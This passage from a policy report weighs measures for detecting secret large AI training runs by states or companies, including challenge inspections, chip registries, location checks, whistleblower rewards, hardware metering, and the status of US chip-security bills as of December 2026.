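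He cites as a precedent the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. The precedent is weaker than it sounds, because under the New START treaty 18 was the annual maximum for each side, the visits were to declared bases, and they stopped in 2020. Visits to undeclared sites are much harder to arrange. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed members to demand them since 1997, but no member is known to have done so. When the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal increased suspicion, but inspectors did not see inside the sites.

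The effectiveness of inspections also depends on who can block them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a council made up initially of the United States and China must approve inspections, and its decisions generally require consensus. Either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, which would make the measure weakest against the two states best able to train a dangerous model.

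A company or criminal group cannot veto inspections, because police with a warrant can enter its buildings. But inspectors still need to know where to go. Scher and colleagues think it is unclear whether governments could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A rating of "medium" is therefore reasonable for a hidden group but too low for a large firm with known addresses.

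### Combining the measures

Rahman's case for optimism about states depends on using several measures together. If four measures each had a 30% chance of exposing a project and worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76% (1 − 0.7^4). The measures may be fairly independent against a company, since a chip seller, an employee and an inspector can each discover the run separately. But a state can influence its registry, police and citizens at once, so if one measure fails, the others are more likely to fail too.

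The most useful measures against a state are the ones it does not control: chip counts at foreign factories, rewards that suppliers in other countries can claim, and asylum for people who leave. Satellites and other national technical means also belong in this group, though they work best against large sites.

### What exists in December 2026

| Measure | Available now | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
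| Chip registry | Sales and export-licence records | A law or treaty requiring owners to register |
| Location checks | Optional monitoring software | A legal requirement, and more secure chips for use against states |
| Whistleblower rewards | The SEC's programme for securities fraud | Final passage of the chip-smuggling bill, and a programme for illegal training runs |
| Memory threshold | A definition in MIRI's draft treaty | A law or treaty that registers clusters |
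| Challenge inspections | Models in other arms-control treaties | A treaty covering AI chips |

The Chip Security Act is probably closest to changing this. Newsroom America reported in November that it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China on 3 December, and that committee members want these bills in the defence bill.

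The act may not require location checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) says it would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including site audits. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits when they should be random or at very short notice. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year to impose a requirement and applies only to chips abroad. It could therefore help expose smuggling to a sanctioned state, but not an American company's secret training run at home.

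Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. Some proposals go further and would have each chip count its own operations, so that inspectors could directly check how much compute a training run used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this metering as still needing research, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to reach enough chips. On that estimate, metering would be widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034 if chipmakers started now.
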